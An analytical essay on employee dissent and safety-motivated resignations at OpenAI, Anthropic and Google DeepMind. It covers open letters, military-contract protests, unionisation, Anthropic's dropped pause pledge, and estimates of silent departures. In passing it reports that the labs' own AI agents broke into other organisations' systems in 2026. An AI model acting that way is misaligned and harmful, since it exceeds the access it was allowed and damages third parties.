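The labs' shares of signatures on two open letters about AI risk seem to have reversed completely. In June 2024, 11 of the 13 signatories of the letter on a right to warn came from OpenAI. In July 2026, almost half the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" came from Anthropic. That list had 1,134 names on the day it appeared, when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied it (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and by September there were over 1,300.

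| Lab | Signatories, June 2024 | Signatories at launch, July 2026 | Rough share of staff who signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 (85%) | 330 (29%) | 7% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 533 (47%) | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (15%) | 191 (17%), from all of Google | 5% at most |

The last column uses estimates of headcount. Anthropic had about 4,600 employees in late July if it grew evenly between the known figures for December and September. OpenAI had about 4,800 if the whole company grew as fast as its technical staff after late 2023, which is a bolder assumption. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the 2024 figure of about 4,000. The true share is lower than the table shows because the lab has grown since then and some of the 191 worked elsewhere at Google, including a security chief in its cloud business.

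The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted AI companies to give up some of their power over employees, whereas those of the 2026 letter asked the American government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder points out that they were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Dario Amodei signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

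Signing a statement that one's chief executive also signed is hardly dissent. Anthropic's large share of the signatures shows that concern about the pace of AI was common there and safe to express, but not that 533 people disagreed with their employer. Still, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names even though two of the main employers supported the statement. Some may value their privacy, but others presumably thought that being named could harm them.

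The signatories also held a wide range of opinions. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an Anthropic operations manager, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely by adding to the race. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed because he thought it prudent to be able to slow down. Coxon, who worked on pretraining there, also signed, then resigned six weeks later.

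Safety researchers used this route more visibly than any other. Hubinger, Marks and Jan Leike signed at Anthropic. At Google, the signatories included Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment, and Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who both left soon afterwards. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter, appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees. If this is the same Saunders, two of the three people who had clearly and publicly left OpenAI over safety by August 2026 were working at Anthropic that summer.

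### Google DeepMind's staff and military contracts

The most persistent dissent at Google DeepMind was about war. In May 2024, roughly 200 people signed an internal letter against military contracts without being invited to by management. They made up about 5 per cent of the lab, a larger share than signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. According to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a software developer at the lab said that managers had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had answered questions at staff meetings with "non-answers" from the communications team. Google had also fired 28 employees in 2024 who had protested against a cloud contract with Israel. Unlike Hubinger and Marks, who used their names, the developer asked the newspaper for anonymity.

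In February 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for terms that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the two companies had signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* reported that 37 engineers and researchers from OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind later asked a court for permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to a government risk designation. They publicly supported a competitor while still employed, which is a stronger form of dissent than signing a statement their own company had approved.

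More than 600 Google employees had opposed the company's AI deal with the Pentagon, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, but Google signed it. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the agreements rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give the companies no right to veto what the government does. The lack of a veto may be why Alex Turner said the deal contained no restrictions.

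DeepMind staff in Britain then turned to unions. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at the lab, 98 per cent backed a request for recognition, which management received in early May. News reports do not say how many members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what other employees think. The organisers want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini. A right to refuse would let someone in Turner's position stay without helping with a contract they found intolerable.

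After months of meetings, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, for a ballot. John Chadfield, a union official, said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and those who did not. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December a vote was approaching for about 1,200 people in the London office. Even a victory might not give staff much say over contracts, because British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, as Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes.

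There is little sign that the lab's safety researchers led this campaign. Bot Mutiny says the staff whom the unions would represent work in product-focused roles, and the organisers' published demands concern military use. Turner worked on safety and objected from inside, but he acted as an individual.

Safety researchers can also air an inconvenient finding by publishing it. A paper showing that a model deceives its users can embarrass a lab without accusing anyone. By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced stricter review and embargo rules that made this harder. According to Nolan, the lab wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. But such rules can also delay a warning, and outsiders who never see a paper cannot tell whether the lab is protecting a trade secret or holding back a warning.

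### How many worried people left silently

Nearly everyone who leaves these labs does so quietly. At the attrition rates used earlier, about 500 people had left Anthropic by the end of August 2026, and about 1,600 had left Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger. Hardly any of these 2,100 people publicly gave a reason related to AI risk. It is harder to estimate how many had such a reason and kept it to themselves.

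Some people left without a statement and made one later. Joe Benton waited two weeks after leaving Anthropic, Engels three weeks after leaving Google DeepMind, Turner five weeks, and Shaya Zarkesh about three months.

These gaps give only a lower bound, because they measure how long people waited before speaking and leave out those who never speak. If *V* people have spoken and a share *s* of all safety-motivated leavers ever does so, the total number of such leavers is *V* / *s*. The two labs had six clear cases by 1 December.

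| Share who ever speak | Safety-motivated leavers | Still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 21% | 28 | 22 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 |

The 21 per cent is OpenAI's figure from 2024. It applies to these two labs only if the safety staff who left OpenAI silently also had safety reasons, as Daniel Kokotajlo suspected. OpenAI's exit agreement also discouraged speech more than the other labs' terms did, which would make 21 per cent too low for them. But the burst of attention in September 2026 made it unusually easy to speak, so a smaller share of those who left earlier may have spoken. A plausible guess is that a few dozen people left the two labs silently over safety, but zero is also consistent with the evidence. Even 54 would be less than 3 per cent of the people who left.

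Interviews don't narrow the range much. The five DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan did not mention AI risk, but only two of them had left. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC found several people who had resigned from Google DeepMind, or were about to, over military uses of AI. None of the labs appears to have published a survey of its employees who left.

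The July list gives another way to estimate how many people left silently. At an ordinary attrition rate of 12 per cent a year, about eight of Google's 191 signatories would have left by the start of December. Five are known to have resigned publicly: Engels, Chughtai, Robert O'Callahan, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori. Unless Google's signatories left much faster than their colleagues, most of those who left after the letter explained why, and few can have left silently. This comparison doesn't cover the years before the letter.

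Classifying a resignation by one motive can also hide a second. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori's objection to existing military contracts with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. But Liguori and Kirsch, who also left over the contracts, had both signed the July statement about losing control of automated AI research.

### When objections changed a decision

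The best-known success came before these disputes, in 2019, when Google withdrew from Maven, an American military AI project, after its staff protested. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the project continued without the company and, according to Computer Weekly, has reportedly helped to choose targets in the Iran war. Google has since scrapped its commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, and the union organisers want it restored.

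Staff pressure may have influenced a safety decision in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. Nolan writes that they did so partly because of growing staff concern, which had produced the July letter. But the companies' own agents had just broken into other organisations' systems, and that alone would have been reason enough to stop and investigate. OpenAI then began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Staff pressure may have made the pauses longer or easier to agree on, but nobody has shown that the pauses depended on it.

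Hubinger, Marks and hundreds of other signatories stayed at Anthropic, which fits the view that open dissent makes resignation unnecessary. But between September and December, nine named people publicly explained why they had left one of the three labs. Besides Benton and Zarkesh, they were the five from Google, Coxon, and David Robinson of OpenAI, and all seven of these had signed the July letter. Signing was not enough to keep those seven at their labs, though it may still have had some calming effect, since worried people are more likely both to sign and to quit.

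The military dispute at Google DeepMind fits the idea that management let staff protest without changing course. Staff wrote letters for two years, and Turner, Kirsch and Liguori left after internal objections had failed and the company had signed the contract. The earlier lack of public resignations therefore partly reflects people who still hoped to persuade management.

Anthropic is a more awkward case because its leaders largely agree with their worried employees about the danger. Telling Amodei that AI might kill everyone therefore doesn't challenge the company's position. The disagreement is over whether the company should keep building, and Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind. Staff could discuss the risk openly without getting any closer to changing that strategy. This shared concern may have kept some people at the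 company, since it is harder to leave colleagues who share your fears than colleagues who dismiss them.

Outsiders still do not know whether Anthropic's staff foresaw the incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that it had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. If an employee warned managers and they went ahead, that would be much stronger evidence than anything now public that protest was absorbed inside the company.

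## Whether a reputation for safety prevents exits or silences them

Many people joined Anthropic because they thought it was the most careful company in a dangerous industry. That reputation could have reduced public resignations over safety by preventing exits, because people who trusted the company had no reason to leave over safety. It could also have silenced people who had lost that trust, so that they left without explaining why or stayed without objecting.

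If a reputation for safety prevented exits, few people left, and those who did had reasons other than safety, such as money or a better project. If it silenced people, some of those who left had safety reasons they haven't made public, and a few of them should come forward once speaking becomes easier.

A reputation for safety could prevent exits by lowering the attrition rate and the share of departing employees who leave over safety, or it could silence them by lowering the share of those employees who give that reason publicly. Low attrition is consistent with both explanations, because unhappy employees may also stay.

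### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, party or state gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and who would be the best critics, are often the first to leave.

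Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes leaving harder. Loyal members put up with decline for longer before they exit, and staying gives them more reason to try to reverse it, which can strengthen voice. Loyalty works best when members might still leave, since managers can safely ignore someone who never will.

Hirschman also argued that members who had sacrificed a lot to join an organisation are slow to notice it getting worse, because admitting it would mean that they had made the sacrifice for nothing. He drew on psychological research which found that people tend to value a group more after an unpleasant initiation. Once members who had sacrificed a lot do admit the decline, he expected them to protest harder than others.

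Leaving an organization does not always free a person from the harm it does. A customer who changes brands escapes the old one's faults, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Hirschman was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. He thought that as the danger grew, people in such a position could become more convinced that they had to stay to prevent the worst.

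The theory predicts that worried employees will stay longer at a lab they joined on principle than they would elsewhere. The few known cases don't show this. Robert O'Callahan took ten months to leave Google DeepMind after writing that he often considered it, and Daniel Kokotajlo took at least five to leave OpenAI. Ivan Vendrov spent only eight months at Anthropic in total, and Jacob Coxon spent four. But these cases include only people who left, and the most loyal employees may still be at their labs.

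The theory also predicts more objections from inside such a lab. Anthropic's staff did sign the July 2026 letter at a higher rate than OpenAI's or Google's, though signing was easy when their chief executive had also signed.

Joining Anthropic is morally difficult for people who fear AI. They usually justify working there on the grounds that the company is more careful than its rivals, and if they stop believing this, they have to accept that they may have been wrong to join. Hirschman's theory therefore predicts that they will leave late and criticise the company strongly when they do. Shaya Zarkesh's doubts did grow slowly, over almost two years at the company and three months outside it, but his criticism was mild. Coxon criticised the company severely, but he had hardly had time to become loyal to it.

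An AI catastrophe would also harm people who had left the lab, so those who quit over the danger have a strong reason to speak publicly. This makes it harder to explain why large numbers would leave over safety and stay silent, unless they think that criticising the most careful lab would help less careful ones.

### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues gives the fullest account of how a sincere concern for safety can make a company hard to criticise from inside. He thinks Anthropic's founders honestly believed the world would be better off if AGI were developed by people who understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. The altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead rests on this belief, and employees who accept it can see a compromise on safety as necessary to stop a worse company from leading.

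The argument depends on Anthropic's rivals being less trustworthy. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to think badly of them, especially Sam Altman's OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff decided that OpenAI also took the danger seriously, they would find it harder to justify, on safety grounds, speeding up their own work.

The same incentive affects individuals. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he had been proud of might have done harm. For someone whose identity depends on doing good, he writes, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Intelligent, well-meaning colleagues with the same biases make the problem harder to see. He fully recognised his own bias only after leaving.

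Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's effect on the world is, on balance, hard to justify. He argues that it sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He says it also helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He also considers Anthropic's hawkish view of its competitors and of China harmful, because it has made cooperation on slowing down more difficult. He does not call for Anthropic to close, and thinks it could do a great deal of good if it questioned the beliefs that got it this far.

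Zarkesh applied the argument to a current dispute about how labs could agree to slow down. OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are usually kept secret by labs. He saw this as a conciliatory gesture, though he accepted that OpenAI might expect to benefit from a limit based on this measure. He feared that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to almost any proposal for a slowdown and be unable to tell whether it was raising them for safety or for competitive advantage.

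If Zarkesh is right, the reputation keeps some employees from forming an objection at all, which is different from preventing exits or silencing people who leave. These employees stay, or leave for other reasons, and would have no objection to report even in an honest exit interview. Safety resignations would then be as rare as if the lab had prevented them by behaving well, even if it behaved no better than its rivals. Zarkesh adds that few people leave Anthropic, so few have experienced the change of perspective he describes, which would also help keep the number of critics low.

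This explanation warrants caution because a motive for believing something does not make it false, and Anthropic may really be more careful than its competitors. Someone who has given up a job and unvested shares also has a motive to believe that leaving was right. The argument can also explain away almost any evidence, because staff who sincerely praise the company could be either accurate or biased.

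The same critics also vouch for much of Anthropic's conduct. Coxon told Axios that he had seen no compromise on safety there. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he considered the company's efforts genuine but believed no company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency and raising awareness of AI's risks.

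The two men differ on whether Anthropic had already compromised on safety. Zarkesh says it had. He says, for example, that Anthropic reversed a decision to end zero data retention, under which it does not keep certain customers' data. Coxon had worked there more briefly, so he had less chance to see a policy change. But neither describes a company that hid a known danger or punished people for raising one. Their testimony supports the view that good conduct kept some people at Anthropic, and it is also what we would expect if colleagues there were as well-meaning as Zarkesh describes.

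### How a reputation can make resignations louder

A reputation for caution can also lead outsiders to hear about more public resignations. Axios called Coxon's exit "particularly striking" because people had traditionally seen Anthropic as more safety-oriented than other labs. Fortune (2026) described it as a sign that employees were "breaking ranks" and asking former colleagues whether they wanted to continue the work.

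Mrinank Sharma had a similar experience in February, when his letter brought him invitations from podcasts and news programmes even though it lacked specifics. So anyone else who left Anthropic around then with a clear safety complaint could easily have found an audience. A lack of interest from reporters is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of clear cases in the months before September 2026.

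The attention may also deter people from resigning publicly. Sharma wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet, and that he had learned from the reaction that "our words have weight". Someone considering a similar letter might have decided to leave without one.

A company's promises also give critics a standard to judge it by. Jan Leike could contrast the computing power OpenAI pledged with what his team received. Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons, and military work became the main subject of protest at Google DeepMind. In both cases, people resigned over a subject the company had made a commitment about. Anthropic had made a more demanding promise than either company, and withdrew it in February 2026.

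### The pledge to pause as a test

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some stronger ones, including protection against theft of its models by the most capable states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

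Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If it paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the altruistic case for staying ahead that Zarkesh describes. Anthropic also argued that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

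The pledge had always been weaker than it sounded. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

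Some employees had nevertheless presented the policy as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself in a way it could not later undo, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He took significant responsibility for the change and expected some people to be upset. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had explicitly described the policy as binding. Staff who had given such assurances had the most reason to feel misled.

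If people stayed at Anthropic because they trusted its written promises, some should have left or objected when the company withdrew this one. But nobody is known to have resigned publicly over the change in the following six months, and no named employee is known to have objected publicly at the time. Sharma had left 15 days before the announcement, and his letter does not mention the policy. Zarkesh is the only former employee known to have cited the change when explaining his departure. Nine months later, he gave it as an example of safety policies giving way to competition, but did not say it was why he left.

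Coxon joined Anthropic around May 2026, more than two months after it dropped the pledge. According to The Straits Times, he still considered the company more cautious than OpenAI. Anthropic had evidently kept its reputation for caution, at least with him, though he was worried enough to quit four months later.

Several explanations fit the lack of protest. Staff who believed that Anthropic had to stay near the front would have found the company's reasoning persuasive. Others may have disliked the decision but kept quiet, either to avoid harming a company they still thought better than its rivals or because they were waiting for their shares to vest. Staff could also have left unnoticed between March and August without publicly explaining why.

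Outside opinion makes it more plausible that employees sincerely agreed with the change. Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first, but within three weeks of the announcement they viewed it more positively, partly because they thought honesty about a company's limits was better than a commitment it would not keep. They remained concerned that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticised the new approach but also thought that breaking a commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. If outside critics could see merit in the decision, employees could too, without any pressure from shares or colleagues.

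The test is also weaker than it appears because the change concerned what Anthropic would do in a future emergency. It took no computing power or staff from anyone, whereas OpenAI's neglect of its promise affected Leike's work every week. An employee could regret the change but see no reason to leave until the company used its new freedom to do something they thought was wrong. Still, the episode suggests that few employees' loyalty depended on the pledge itself.

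### Google DeepMind as a comparison

Public resignations were at least as rare at Google DeepMind as at Anthropic, even though Google DeepMind never presented itself as the careful alternative to the other labs. This is evidence against a reputation for safety being the main reason Anthropic had so few. Under the wide definition, which includes warnings and objections to harmful uses, each lab had one case before September 2026. By then Google DeepMind had about 13,000 staff-years, counted from the merger, and Anthropic had about 4,900, so Google DeepMind's rate was less than half of Anthropic's. Two-year retention was also almost the same at both labs.

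Reputation therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and it may not be needed at all. Public safety resignations were rare at two of the three labs, so it is just as reasonable to ask why OpenAI had more. OpenAI went through the crisis over Altman's dismissal, its safety team says the company broke a promise to provide computing power, and its exit contract angered former staff.

The comparison is a poor test of reputation's effect because Google DeepMind's staff work in a much larger company, often under British contracts, and its safety researchers may be a smaller share of the workforce. Google DeepMind also has some reputation for safety, which might have a modest effect of its own, since it employs well-known safety researchers and Demis Hassabis has warned about the risk of extinction from AI.

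Its employees may also have kept quiet because they thought AGI was inevitable, as most of the colleagues O'Callahan spoke to in 2025 did. People who believe nothing can stop a technology have little reason to object to it or resign over it. They have more reason to protest about a contract that their employer can refuse to sign, and hundreds of employees at Google DeepMind did so.

### Splitting the gap

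Labs can differ in public safety resignations per employee because their employees leave at different rates, leave for different reasons, or differ in whether they state those reasons publicly. SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI employees are 1.65 times as likely to leave as Anthropic employees. Suppose OpenAI also has ten times as many public safety resignations per employee as Anthropic. Then a person who leaves OpenAI is about six times as likely (10 ÷ 1.65) to leave over safety and say so publicly as a person who leaves Anthropic.

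Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum, so that each factor has a definite share of the total:

ln 10 = ln 1.65 + ln 6.06

2.30 = 0.50 + 1.80

Leaving accounts for 0.50 / 2.30, or 22 per cent of the gap. The other 78 per cent lies in motives and in speaking.

The actual counts give a wide range of answers. The calculation is impossible for Anthropic's clear cases up to August 2026, because three cases against none gives an infinite ratio, so the table below uses the wider definitions for that period. In each range for Anthropic, the first figure assumes that it had half as many staff-years as OpenAI, and the second that it had the same number. The headcounts used earlier suggest about 4,900 staff-years for Anthropic and, very roughly, 7,000 for OpenAI, a ratio between those two assumptions. For Google DeepMind, the table assumes twice OpenAI's staff-years since the merger and a leaving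 ratio of 1.5, based on the 33 and 22 per cent who left within two years.

| OpenAI compared with | Cases | OpenAI's rate relative to the other lab's | Share of the gap due to leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to August 2026, including warnings | 4 and 1 | 2 to 4 times | 72% to 36% |
| Anthropic, to August 2026, also including harmful uses | 5 and 1 | 2.5 to 5 times | 55% to 31% |
| Google DeepMind, to August 2026, same definition | 5 and 1 | 10 times | 18% |
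| Anthropic, to 1 December 2026, clear cases only | 4 and 3 | 0.7 to 1.3 times | No clear gap to split |
| Google DeepMind, to 1 December 2026, including warnings and harmful uses | 6 and 6 | 2 times | 58% |

So the tenfold gap in the example is about right for Google DeepMind before September 2026, but too large for Anthropic. Leaving could explain between about a third and almost three-quarters of Anthropic's early gap. By December, the gap had almost closed or reversed.

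Even these ranges are too narrow, because there are so few cases. With five cases at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, and treating each case as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for OpenAI's rate runs from 1.1 to more than 400 times Google DeepMind's. The interval for the comparison with Anthropic includes the possibility that OpenAI's underlying rate was lower. The retention figures are also uncertain. If Anthropic's true two-year retention was anywhere from 71 to 87 per cent, differences in departure rates would explain between 6 and 40 per cent of a tenfold gap. If OpenAI's safety staff left four times as fast as those elsewhere, as they may have in 2024, those differences would explain 60 per cent of it.

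Like Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI, the calculation cannot show how much of the remainder comes from people's motives for leaving and how much from whether they spoke about them. The months after Coxon's announcement offer some evidence on which mattered more. Speaking became much easier in September 2026, so if many people had silently left Anthropic or Google DeepMind over safety between 2023 and 2025, some of them should have come forward, but hardly any did. The people who explained their exits that autumn had all left within the previous few months, except Jeff Wu, whose departure date and reasons for leaving Anthropic are unknown.

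Suppose 20 earlier leavers had kept a safety reason to themselves. If each had a 20 per cent chance of speaking that autumn, the chance that all 20 would stay silent is about 1 per cent. If each had only a 5 per cent chance, it rises to 36 per cent. The lower figure is possible, because a departure from two years earlier is not news and many former employees now have jobs that depend on good relations with the labs. But unless such people were very reluctant to speak even then, few early leavers can have been hiding a safety reason, and most people who were silent before September 2026 either had other reasons for leaving or had not yet left.
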